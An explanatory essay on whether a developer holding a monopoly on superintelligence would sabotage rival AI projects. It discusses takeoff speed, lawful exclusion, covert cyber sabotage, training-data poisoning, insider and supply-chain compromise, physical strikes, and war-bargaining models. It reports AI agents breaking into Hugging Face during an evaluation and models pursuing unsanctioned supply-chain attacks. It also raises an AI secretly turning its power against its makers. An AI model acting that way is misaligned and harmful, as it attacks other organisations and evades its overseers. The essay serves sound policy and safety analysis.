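# Sabotage of rival AI projects by a leading developer, and how long a monopoly on superintelligence could last

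## The idea of a monopoly on superintelligence, and why its holder might attack rivals

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, and an actor has a monopoly on it while it is the only one that has it. Suppose a company reaches superintelligence on 1 January and its nearest rival will get there on 1 July. In those six months, the company can sell the system's work, test the system for faults, or open talks with the rival or with governments. It can also use the system for sabotage, which means deliberately delaying or disabling the rival's AI project, whether covertly or openly. There is no evidence that anyone has yet held such a monopoly, so whether a holder would choose sabotage, and how long its monopoly would then last, are questions for strategic theory and forecasting.

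The leader is the developer furthest ahead, and a follower is any developer trying to catch up. Lead time, six months in this example, is how long a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. A developer can lead without having superintelligence. The company was presumably ahead the previous autumn, when neither firm had superintelligence, and may still be ahead in August, when both do.

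The company's lead is also a monopoly from January to July. Whether that monopoly gives it a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an advantage large enough to allow complete world domination, depends on what the company can do in that time. A firm with a brilliant system but a fixed stock of chips and no army might not come close in six months. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale considers what materials each supposed route to such an advantage requires and how long the actor would need to control the AI. A cyberweapon needs only a computer, while a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium. Six months could therefore be enough time for a route that needs only software, but too short for one that depends on factories.

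Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control such things as taxation and territory. If the company has the advantage but doesn't use it to dominate the world, many governments still make their own decisions, so there is no singleton. The definition also covers more than dictatorship, including a democratic world republic, a machine that enforces a few background rules almost unseen, and even a moral code that spreads because its followers give one another preferential treatment. Some of these could form without anyone ever having had a monopoly.

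### Bostrom's argument from the speed of takeoff

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asks whether one project could get so far ahead that it could dictate the future. His answer depends on how long the takeoff (the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence) lasts compared with the leading project's head start over the next one.

A takeoff might be short because the AI can work on its own improvement. Bostrom writes the rate of change of intelligence, I, as optimisation power, O (the skilled effort that goes into improving the system), divided by recalcitrance, R (how strongly the system resists improvement):

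dI/dt = O/R

At first people supply nearly all of O. Past a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system itself supplies most of it, so each gain in I raises O and brings the next gain sooner. If O comes entirely from the system, growth is exponential when R stays constant and faster when R falls as the system improves. In one example, R falls in inverse proportion to I, and the AI's capacity doubles every 18 months while people do the work. After the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capacity grows a thousandfold in a little under 18 months. Bostrom offers these curves only as illustrations. Nobody knows how R behaves around human level, and he does not rule out a slow takeoff.

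Bostrom gauges the gap between the leader and the runner-up by looking at six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union. The second country was behind by about 49 months with the atomic bomb, 36 with the hydrogen bomb, 4 with satellites, 1 with human spaceflight, 4 with intercontinental missiles and 60 with missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. Espionage and open publication helped many of the laggards, and Bostrom adds that simply showing something can be done encourages others to try.

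A fast takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, which is shorter than these gaps, so the leader would almost certainly finish before anyone else had started. A slow takeoff lasts many years or decades, and several projects would probably go through it at the same time. For anything in between, Bostrom thinks either outcome could easily happen.

He then works through a middle case with the same six-month lead as the example above. The whole takeoff lasts a year, with nine months from human level to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence. When the leader finishes at month 12, the follower is six months into its own takeoff and still three months short of the crossover. The leader has a superintelligence, while the follower has a system that still depends mostly on human engineers. The lead is still six months, but the difference in ability has become enormous because ability grows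 fastest near the end of the takeoff.

Bostrom accepts that followers can narrow a leader's advantage by copying, but doubts that this effect keeps growing as the lead widens. A follower who is far enough behind may be unable to use what it learns, for instance because the leader has moved to a kind of system that the follower cannot yet build. A leader who is far enough ahead may be able to stop leaks or sabotage its competitors. If the leader in the middle case disables the follower's project before it catches up, a lead of six months can become permanent control.

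Many people think it unrealistic that a single project would win. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, which takes the opposite view, paraphrases their objection. They say that sudden jumps in technology are very rare and that one project is unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. They expect something more like the Industrial Revolution, in which growth spreads through trade and theft, and weaker parties form coalitions against the strongest. Much of this dispute again depends on timing. A coalition that needs a year to form can't counter a six-month lead in a one-year takeoff, but it may be enough in a takeoff that lasts twenty years.

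So one project would end up alone if the takeoff is short compared with the gap. The six historical gaps are fairly weak evidence of how long that gap would be, since they come from state programmes that had to build bombs and rockets. Bostrom himself says that large software projects might be a closer analogy but offer few clear examples.

Bostrom also distinguishes between having a decisive strategic advantage and using it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 but did not impose a world order by force. A leader in AI might also hold back, for example out of caution or because of the cost. Bostrom still thinks a power with superintelligence and a large enough advantage would be more likely to use that advantage.

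### Who might hold the monopoly

A company is the obvious candidate to hold the monopoly while companies build the most capable models. It would have the system, the people who understand it, and a great deal of money. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, values the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI at about 1.2 and 1.25 trillion dollars. But the company would have no army and would be subject to some government's laws. Bostrom expects governments to try to nationalise any project on their territory that they believe is close to takeoff, so a company's monopoly could pass to a state well before the six months are up. Control could also pass to an individual or a smaller group. Pimpale raises the possibility that a rogue employee could command the AI for a few hours, or that the leaders of a military coup could hold it for a few days.

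A government could take over a company's project or run its own. Bostrom notes that the Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but the US military controlled them and answered to the US government. Governments also have spies and soldiers, and Bostrom thinks a powerful state might steal a foreign project, or destroy one it cannot acquire. RAND, a policy research organisation, has already published a strategy for securing American geopolitical advantage on an uncertain path to superintelligence. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises its main advice as keeping the country's options open, since so much about the next phase of AI is unknown.

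The holder could also be an AI system acting for itself, in which case the company in the example would wrongly believe that it had a monopoly. Bostrom considers this point very important. He says that whoever controls the first superintelligence would probably have a decisive strategic advantage, but that the system itself holds the power and might use it against its makers as well as everyone else. An AI would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach or bribe. If it were a single unified agent, it would also have no internal factions to fear, which would make a long secret plan easier to carry out.

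In late November 2026 the most likely holders are companies, and two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, are about level. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The newsletter writer Zvi, in *AI #195*, reports that the two models match on the ECI, the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI, and Parekh likewise gives each company a model score of 174. On the index of another evaluator, Artificial Analysis, Fable leads only at its maximum setting and otherwise ties at 62, according to Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Astra comes first on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design and cybersecurity, though Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rate it as bad at software engineering.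 These rankings cover only released models, and outsiders cannot rank the unreleased ones. There is no evidence that anybody has superintelligence. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that experts say it may arrive as soon as next year, and Zvi, in *AI #196*, was still writing on 26 November about what happens "if we build" it. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), President Trump called the United States the world leader in superintelligence at a summit on 19 November, but he said that it was already "unleashing extraordinary prosperity", so he evidently meant today's AI.

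### Why the holder might attack

One motive for attacking rivals is to keep power. In the example, the company loses its monopoly on 1 July and must then bargain with an equal. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use its technological superiority to prevent others from catching up, especially in areas essential to its security. A leader with this motive has a reason to attack even a friendly and careful rival, because any second superintelligence ends the monopoly. The motive fits all three kinds of holder. A company may want the profits, a government may want supremacy, and an AI system may want the freedom to pursue whatever goals it has.

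A leader with no wish to dominate anyone may still attack out of fear of what a rival will do with its own superintelligence. "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicts that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage, and treats the race with China as a matter of the free world's survival. A six-month lead gives little safety to a leader who believes this, since the rival will soon have superintelligence too. Attacking during those six months would be preventive, meaning that the attacker strikes now because it expects the target to become stronger later, even if the target has threatened nobody. (A pre-emptive attack answers an assault that the attacker believes is imminent.) The rival can reason the same way about the leader, and has cause to do so earlier because the leader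 will get superintelligence first.

The remaining motive is fear that a careless rival will lose control of its AI. A follower half a year behind is under pressure to hurry. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) write that developers in a race may invest less in safety research, accept fewer delays for testing, and forgo control methods that use computing power or reduce performance. They also think it plausible that the risk of destruction by AI, up to human extinction, would not be very small. A leader that trusts its own controls could stop a rival's project because it believes the project endangers everyone.

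Bostrom and colleagues write that if technology makes a catastrophic failure of global coordination more likely, one response could be to prefer paths of development that give some actor a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use if necessary to stabilise the world. That might mean centralising control of the dangerous technology, or monitoring everyone closely enough to intercept a destructive use. They have dangerous technologies in general in mind, but the argument is easily extended to a rival AI laboratory whose only fault is haste, and a leader in a hurry might do so on thin evidence. The argument also assumes that the leader is right to trust its own system, although a leader who reached superintelligence first in a race has probably skipped some precautions too.

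An observer would struggle to tell these motives apart from the attack alone, and a holder may have more than one. Each motive would take something different to remove. Proof that the rival has its AI under control should calm a leader who fears an accident. It would not reassure a leader who fears the rival's intentions, and may alarm that leader further, because a controllable superintelligence is a better weapon. That leader would want verifiable limits on what the rival can do. A leader who wants to be the sole dominant power will accept only that the rival stays behind. Such a leader has a strong incentive to claim safety as its motive, because safety is the most respectable of the three reasons. One rough test of that claim is whether the leader first offered the rival its own safety methods, as a leader worried only about carelessness could do. Refusing to share them would prove little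 by itself, because they might also help the rival build a stronger system, but sabotaging a project without having offered any help makes the leader's stated reason harder to believe.

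## How a leader could slow or disable a rival's project

To stop a follower, a leader has to find something the follower needs and can't quickly replace. Training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, large data centres to house them, and a great deal of electricity and cooling, according to a paper by the think tank Brookings on building such centres overseas. A project also needs algorithms, skilled staff and money. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, and the follower's later work builds on them.

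The setback, meaning how long one act of sabotage delays its target, depends largely on how hard these things are to replace. Chips are probably the hardest. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, describes clusters of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Factories in Taiwan make and package most such chips, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, warns that moving the supply chains to the United States would take years. A follower that loses a data centre may be able to rent capacity elsewhere. If it can't, it needs a new building, power connection and set of scarce chips.

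Weights are valuable but easy to copy. RAND points out in a report on protecting weights that they embody a developer's whole investment in data, algorithms and computing, so a thief gets the benefit of all three. A leader has less use for a follower's weights because its own model is better, and deleting them would achieve little if the follower has a backup. The follower's algorithms can't be fully deleted because they are partly in people's heads. The follower can replace staff and money as long as it can attract recruits and investors, which may become difficult once a competitor has a far better product.

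A leader can lawfully hold a rival back by denying it things it has no right to, such as a competitor's model, foreign chips or an employee's continued service. Sabotage interferes with what the rival already has, for example by corrupting its training data. Lawful exclusion may do more harm than sabotage. A rival that can't buy new chips for three years probably loses more than one that has to repeat a month of training.

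### Lawful exclusion

The mildest option is to refuse a follower access to the leader's model, as any developer can do to its own customers. The follower's engineers lose a tool, and the company perhaps loses a source of material for distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). The follower notices immediately and can switch to its own model or a third company's.

OpenAI did something like this to Cursor, a coding tool that competes with OpenAI's Codex. Elon Musk's company SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to buy the startup behind Cursor for $60 billion, and completed the purchase in August. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to end Cursor's contract, and proposed a shutoff date of 12 November. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service, given its experience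 of Musk's companies breaking contracts. Shah and Kalia, reporting for Reuters, add that the change of ownership gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel.

This was exclusion, since OpenAI used a right in its contract, announced the decision and gave about eleven weeks' notice. The decision may also have helped OpenAI commercially. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the withdrawal makes model access a competitive tool. The setback to Cursor is probably modest, because although it loses contractual access to future OpenAI models, IDC notes that its users can still connect supported OpenAI models through their own accounts.

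A government can cut off far more people at once. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to comply. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government was concerned about a possible way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration and thought the flaws it exposed were minor ones that other public models could also find.

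The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the dispute lasted 18 days and quotes the letter that ended it, which informed Anthropic that it no longer needed an export licence for the models. According to the broadcaster DW, Anthropic had agreed to conditions that included proactively looking for and dealing with security risks.

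This order shows that a state can deny a leading model to foreign developers within hours if the model's developer is in its territory. It was not an attack on a rival's project, since the government's stated concern was security and the company that suffered most was American. Such an order can also harm the leading developer. Anthropic lost all its customers for these models, and a laboratory whose foreign researchers can't use its best model may work more slowly.

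Export controls on chips are slower but potentially much more damaging. The United States first restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has revised the rules several times since. Such controls are public, and only a government can impose them. They work best when the follower has no other supplier. The follower can keep using the chips it already has, so the harm grows over time as the leader adds chips faster than the follower can.

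Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare AI chips with uranium, another scarce input that states tried to control. They propose monitoring shipments, tracking inventories and giving chips a way to report their location, so that governments can catch smugglers. They mainly want to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states, but a government could use the same methods to enforce controls on a major rival. Tracking chips would still count as exclusion, while remotely switching off chips that a rival had already bought would be much closer to sabotage.

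Any leader with enough money can hire away a follower's staff. The follower knows who has left, but may not know what they took with them. RAND, in a study of how to protect algorithmic insights, describes the risk of leaks as broad and centred on people, and treats compartmentalisation (letting each person know only part of the work) as a core principle of security. But compartmentalisation may make hiring more damaging, because losing someone hurts more when few others understand their work. Without it, the colleagues who stay still know how to do the work, and the follower probably needs weeks or months to find replacements. Hiring away staff should also become less effective later in a takeoff, when AI systems do most of the research and chips matter more than people.

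### Covert sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues describe possible interventions ranging from covert operations that degrade training runs to physical damage that disables infrastructure. They have in mind states threatening any rival that bids for dominance, but a leader could use the same methods on the projects behind it.

If someone tampers with a rival's training run and the new model comes out weaker than expected, the engineers can't easily tell whether to blame an attacker or their own design, since training runs can also go badly without sabotage. If they find the interference within a day, they can return to an earlier saved copy of the model and lose little. But they could lose three months looking for a mistake of their own. Similar confusion helped Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges.

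One method that requires few resources is to contaminate the rival's training data. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* cites research which found that corrupting a language model takes a nearly constant number of poisoned samples, however large the training set is. But this doesn't show that the attack would cause a long delay. A few bad samples might give the model one fault while leaving most of its abilities intact, and a developer that finds the fault can clean the data and train again.

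Even a failed attack could delay the follower, because the follower would have to stop and check the rest of its systems. One rough guide to the length of the delay is an incident from the summer of 2026, when AI agents running a cyber evaluation for OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its infrastructure, and did not restart one large run until 28 August. A laboratory that found an intruder in its own training cluster might well need longer than OpenAI, which was the source of the break-in rather than its victim.

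A leader could also bribe, threaten or persuade an insider to work for it. The insider could interfere with anything the job gives access to, and the follower might never find out. Intelligence services have the most practice at this, though a rich company could try it. The follower can dismiss an insider it catches, but it may then restrict everyone's access in case there are others, which would slow research for as long as the restrictions last.

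A leader could also compromise a rival's hardware through its suppliers. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that a national project which relied on existing supply chains might build hidden Chinese components into its most sensitive data centres. That warning is about a follower attacking the leader, but a leader in the United States would have similar opportunities, because American companies design many of the chips that other countries want. Mostly states could do this, because they can pressure manufacturers. If the follower discovers that it can't trust its chips, it has to replace them, and the new ones may have to come from the same few factories.

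### What AI can already do against a computer network

A leader with superintelligence would presumably use it for the cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested today's models on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The task has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete run in April 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the first score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the results for May.

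| Reported in 2026 | Model | Complete runs | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| April | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | not given |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | not given |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not given |
| July | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

With ten attempts per model, a difference of one run means little, but a rise from none to six in two months is a clear change. The July figure comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), in which AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, assessed a model by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. By then, four publicly released models with private weights had completed the range, the best in 7 of 10 attempts. AISI had listed no newer result for the range on its blog by 26 October.

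The range is much easier to attack than a well-defended laboratory. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in. The designers deliberately left a path to the end, across only about 20 machines. There are no defenders or defensive tools, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. A model that succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts still fails in 4, and in a real laboratory the first failure might alert the security team. Taking over a network is also a different task from quietly spoiling a training run for months.

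In later tests, the security company Irregular gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges involving real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. It solved none in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Covert sabotage also requires the attacker to stay hidden after getting in. In a separate set of tests, the model scored 52% on evading detection, almost the same as its predecessor's 51%.

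OpenAI's assessment of the same model is more alarming. *Path to Astra* places it at the company's "Critical" level, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In tests led by experts, it chained attacks together to break out of a hardened browser and run commands on the computer. This is strong evidence that good software alone won't keep such a model out. But neither OpenAI nor Irregular describes an attack on a laboratory whose staff were watching for intruders and responding to them.

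Real laboratories may be less secure than they should be. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes the Gladstone report, in which former insiders blamed poor controls on a culture that puts speed before security. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the magazine that American AI companies were badly matched against Chinese attackers. A follower could use AI to find and repair its own weaknesses, and one only months behind would have a strong model to do it with. The abilities of current models are roughly the minimum that a leader with superintelligence would have, but they can't show how much a follower's own AI would help it resist.

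An AI system might also attack without orders. AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October it published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack during an incident at the institute. Neither case involved an attempt to preserve a lead, but both suggest that a leader might have to restrain its own system before deciding anything about its rivals.

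### Physical strikes on data centres

The most violent option is to destroy the data centres where a follower trains its models, or their power supply. A state could do this with missiles, drones or saboteurs on the ground. A company would need a state to do it for it, and an AI system would need control of weapons or of the people who use them. A missile strike would clearly be an attack rather than a technical failure, although the attacker might try to hide who launched it.

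Data centres have already become targets in war. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, which monitors the industry, as saying this was the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider. Two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region went offline. Amazon described structural damage and disrupted power in a statement carried by Fortune (2026). Kahn (2026) reports that banking and payment services failed. Some services were still disrupted on 11 March.

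Iran attacked these commercial cloud centres as part of a wider war, not to preserve a lead in AI, but the attack shows that drones can put very expensive buildings out of service for more than a week. A follower whose chips survived might recover in weeks by repairing the power and cooling. If the strike destroyed the chips, the follower would have to replace them from the same limited supply as everyone else. The follower could reduce the danger by spreading its training over several sites, so the attacker would have to hit more of them.

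### Comparing the means

Most of the setbacks below are rough estimates, based on how long the damaged input takes to replace. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as open research questions how effective each method is and how long it takes to produce chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of capability. The entries for visibility and reversibility are also judgements, except where a case above supports them.

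| Means | Setback | Visibility | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing access to a model | Days to a few months (estimate) | The follower knows immediately | High: the supplier can restore access within a day |
| Export controls on a model | 18 days without access in the Anthropic case (observed); effect on rival projects unknown | Public | High: the government can lift them |
| Export controls on chips | Months to several years (estimate) | Public | Sales can resume, but the follower has lost the time |
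| Hiring away staff | Weeks to months (estimate) | The follower knows who has left | Partial: it can recruit others, but the leavers keep what they know |
| Covert cyber sabotage | Days if the follower finds it early, months if it doesn't (estimate) | Low at first | Usually high, with saved copies and clean data |
| Interference through insiders | Weeks to months (estimate) | Low, perhaps permanently | Partial: distrust may last after the person has gone |
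| Interference through suppliers | Months to years (estimate) | Low until the follower inspects its equipment | Low: it may have to replace its chips |
| Physical strikes | At least ten days of disrupted cloud services in the Gulf (observed); months to years for a destroyed training centre (estimate) | Obvious at once | Low: the follower has to rebuild |

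## Whether a leader would attack: the costs, risks and motives that decide it

Every method in the table above can fail, and some could start a war, so a leader able to attack may still do better by waiting. A simple model illustrates what the choice depends on, though nobody has measured the numbers in it.

Suppose the leader has a monopoly on superintelligence and one follower is trying to catch up. If the leader attacks, war breaks out with probability w. If there is no war, the sabotage works with probability p and the leader keeps its monopoly. If the sabotage fails, the follower catches up and the two share power. If the leader waits, the follower catches up with probability q and the two share power. With probability 1 − q, the follower never catches up and the leader keeps its monopoly.

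Give war a value of 0 and monopoly a value of 1, and call the value of shared power s. The expected values are then:

Attack = (1 − w) × [p + (1 − p) × s]

Wait = q × s + (1 − q)

With w = 0.1, p = 0.8 and q = 0.9, attacking is worth 0.72 + 0.18s and waiting is worth 0.1 + 0.9s. Attacking is therefore better only if s is below about 0.86.

A leader who values resources linearly considers half of everything worth half as much as all of it, so if sharing power means an even split, s is 0.5. Attacking is worth 0.81 to this leader and waiting is worth 0.55, so it attacks. A leader who is nearly satisfied with a share might have an s of 0.95. Attacking is then worth 0.891 and waiting is worth 0.955, so it waits. A monopoly would be only slightly better for this leader than what it will probably have anyway, and that gain doesn't justify a 10 per cent chance of war.

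The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | The leader attacks if s is below |
|---|---|
| None (w = 0.1, p = 0.8, q = 0.9) | 0.86 |
| War is more likely (w = 0.4) | 0.49 |
| Sabotage is less reliable (p = 0.5) | 0.78 |
| The follower may well fail by itself (q = 0.5) | 0.69 |

A 40 per cent risk of war is just enough to make the linear leader wait. Unreliable sabotage deters it much less, and it would still attack if sabotage worked only one time in four. In the model, a failed attack leaves the leader no worse off, because the two sides share power as they would have done anyway. In reality, the follower might retaliate. If a failed attack were as bad as war, the threshold would drop from 0.86 to 0.69, and the linear leader would still attack.

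The model also treats successful sabotage as permanent, although most of the setbacks estimated earlier last for weeks, months or a few years. A leader that gains only a few months each time has to keep attacking. If each attack carries a 10 per cent risk of war, five attacks carry a combined risk of 41 per cent, enough to deter the linear leader.

The most important omission is that the follower might attack first. Suppose that, if the leader waits, the follower might launch an attack as bad for the leader as war. A 7 per cent chance of such an attack is enough to make the nearly satisfied leader attack, because it lowers the value of waiting to slightly less than 0.89. That leader has no interest in dominating anyone, but attacks because it can't rely on the follower to hold back.

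A country that is behind might well have reason to attack. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay on a scenario of very fast AI progress, compares superintelligence to a nuclear monopoly. It argues that whoever gets it first has a strong incentive to use it immediately, and whoever is on course to get it second has a strong incentive to prevent that. The essay suggests that if America were three months ahead of China, China might consider striking American data centres. It also suggests that this period could produce a deal for a joint international project, but leaves readers to judge how likely that is.

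### Why a follower can't credibly promise restraint

Fighting destroys things that both sides value, so some deal to divide power should leave both better off than a war would. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why rational states sometimes fail to reach such a deal. One of his answers is that a state whose power is growing can't commit itself to behave well once it is strong.

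In his model, a rising state faces a declining one. For AI, the rising state is the follower and the declining one is the leader, whose advantage is about to disappear. Let f₁ be the follower's chance of winning a war today and f₂ its higher chance from the next period onwards. Once it is stronger, it will demand so much that the leader is only just willing to accept rather than fight. The follower would like to avoid an attack now, but the most it can hand over now is everything there is to divide today. It can promise to be modest later, but nobody stands above the two to enforce the promise. The leader does better to attack if

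δf₂ − f₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here c is the leader's cost of war, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight each side gives the next period relative to the present one. For a patient leader, δ is close to 1 and the right-hand side is close to zero, so a moderate rise in the follower's strength can be enough. The leader incurs the cost of war once but would have to live with the worse bargain in every later period.

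Both sides in this model understand each other's power and motives, and both would like to avoid the costs of war. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it dislikes the terms it will have to accept in peacetime, not because it expects an invasion. Similarly, a company that expects to lose its monopoly on 1 July could want to stop its rival even if it were certain the rival would never attack, because from July onwards the rival could bargain as an equal.

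Fearon's main historical example is July 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, partly because a stronger Russia could press harder in the Balkans and destabilise Austria-Hungary. Even if Russia had wanted to promise moderation, it would have been tempted to take advantage once it was strong enough to make Austria give way. Fearon doesn't think this problem caused the war on its own. Germany seems to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, so fear of decline mainly made Germany more willing to take risks. A leader in AI might likewise need some other trigger, such as a crisis over Taiwan, before fear of a follower led it to attack.

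Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, generalises the argument. Two sides that can't make binding promises will fight if power shifts between them in one period by more than the bargaining surplus, meaning the amount left over after each side has received what it could secure by fighting. If war destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, and the rising side's chance of winning goes up by Δ, patient states fight when

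Δ(1 − d) > d

Suppose that a follower's chance of winning a confrontation rises from 5 to 50 per cent as soon as it gets superintelligence. Δ is then 0.45, and the leader prefers to fight unless war would destroy more than about 31 per cent of what is at stake. If the same rise takes place in ten equal steps, with time to bargain between them, Δ is only 0.045 at each step, and the leader prefers peace if war would destroy more than about 4 per cent. A sudden change in power is therefore much more dangerous than a gradual one of the same size, and a fast takeoff could make the change very sudden.

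The size of the jump also matters when the two sides bargain over a source of power. Fearon's example is Finland, which refused in 1939 to give Stalin some small islands, partly because it feared he would use them to press for more. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which two states can always avoid war by making small concessions, as long as each one changes their relative power only a little. In Powell's version, war requires a fairly large jump in relative power. A leader might therefore be able to let a follower train slightly larger models each year, adjusting the terms each time. Agreeing on a training run that could produce superintelligence would be harder, because permitting that one run might give away most of the leader's advantage.

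Powell adds that a state may also have reason to attack because deterrence has to continue indefinitely. It may prefer to fight if maintaining its defences over the long run would be a greater burden than it expects from trying to remove the threat. A leader who shares the world with a second superintelligence might need to guard its networks, factories and population against it for decades, which could make one early attack seem less burdensome.

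The danger of surprise attack makes bargaining harder still. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise. Repeated dealings don't help, because the loser of the first round is dead. In his model, no stable peace exists if striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, as a share of the stakes. If it raises that chance from 30 to 70 per cent, peace can be stable only if those costs are at least 40 per cent of the stakes.

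Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages alone explain many wars. European leaders in 1914 believed that attacking gave them an advantage, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons before July. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly aggravate other disputes by narrowing the range of acceptable deals. This is less reassuring for superintelligence, because rivals would not have lived peacefully with it for years, and neither side would know how large the advantage of striking first was.

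*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI. A state that breaks a treaty can normally expect to lose trade and military cooperation, but nobody can impose such a penalty on a state with a decisive strategic advantage. The essay estimates a more than 50 per cent chance that a country that develops superintelligence alone would gain this advantage, and therefore predicts that other countries will be very reluctant to let a rival develop superintelligence unchallenged.

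This better explains why a follower would attack than why a leader would. While the leader has its monopoly, nobody can enforce its promises. When the follower catches up, the leader still has its own superintelligence and can punish the follower for breaking promises. Shared power could then be quite tolerable for the leader, and s quite high, unless the follower soon overtakes it.

There may also be ways to make promises believable. Fearon notes that a rising state can hand over or limit some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they allowed their neighbours compensating gains. A follower could give up chips or accept a cap on the size of its training runs. Giving up what its researchers know would be much harder, and a cap works only if the leader can check it. The essay on AI and war suggests better lie detection, so that leaders could show they mean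 to keep a treaty. It also suggests superintelligent systems that refuse to help their own country disempower others, but this would require proof that the system in use is the one that refuses and that the government has no other system.

*Hedging for Better Bets* is more optimistic about power shifts. In its model, a declining state doesn't know whether a rising state's interests conflict with its own, and it adopts limited containment, short of war. This reduces a hostile rising state's incentive to pretend to be friendly, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. The declining state can then avoid preventive war even if the shift in power is large. War is rational only when the declining state knows that the two sides' goals are incompatible.

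A leader in AI could follow this strategy by refusing a follower access to its models, or by restricting chip sales, while it watches how the follower responds. Six months may be too short for a follower to establish a record of cooperation. The strategy also can't help if the leader's goal is the monopoly itself, because any follower's success would defeat that goal.

### What the leader doesn't know about the follower

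In the simple model, the leader knows how likely the follower is to catch up, but a real leader would have to guess. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid power shifts come from deliberate military investment, which a state can hide, rather than from economic growth. If other states can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it, and peace prevails. If they can't, the state may be tempted to finish the work in secret and present its new strength as an accomplished fact. Its adversary knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

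In the transparent case, the follower has to give up its project to keep the peace, but both sides avoid a war and the leader has no need to attack on suspicion.

A leader can see only part of a rival's AI project. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that satellites can show a data centre's capacity but not which algorithms it is running or how capable the resulting AI is. Spies inside the project could supply that information. Without them, the leader will know less about rival AI as developers keep their best models to themselves for longer.

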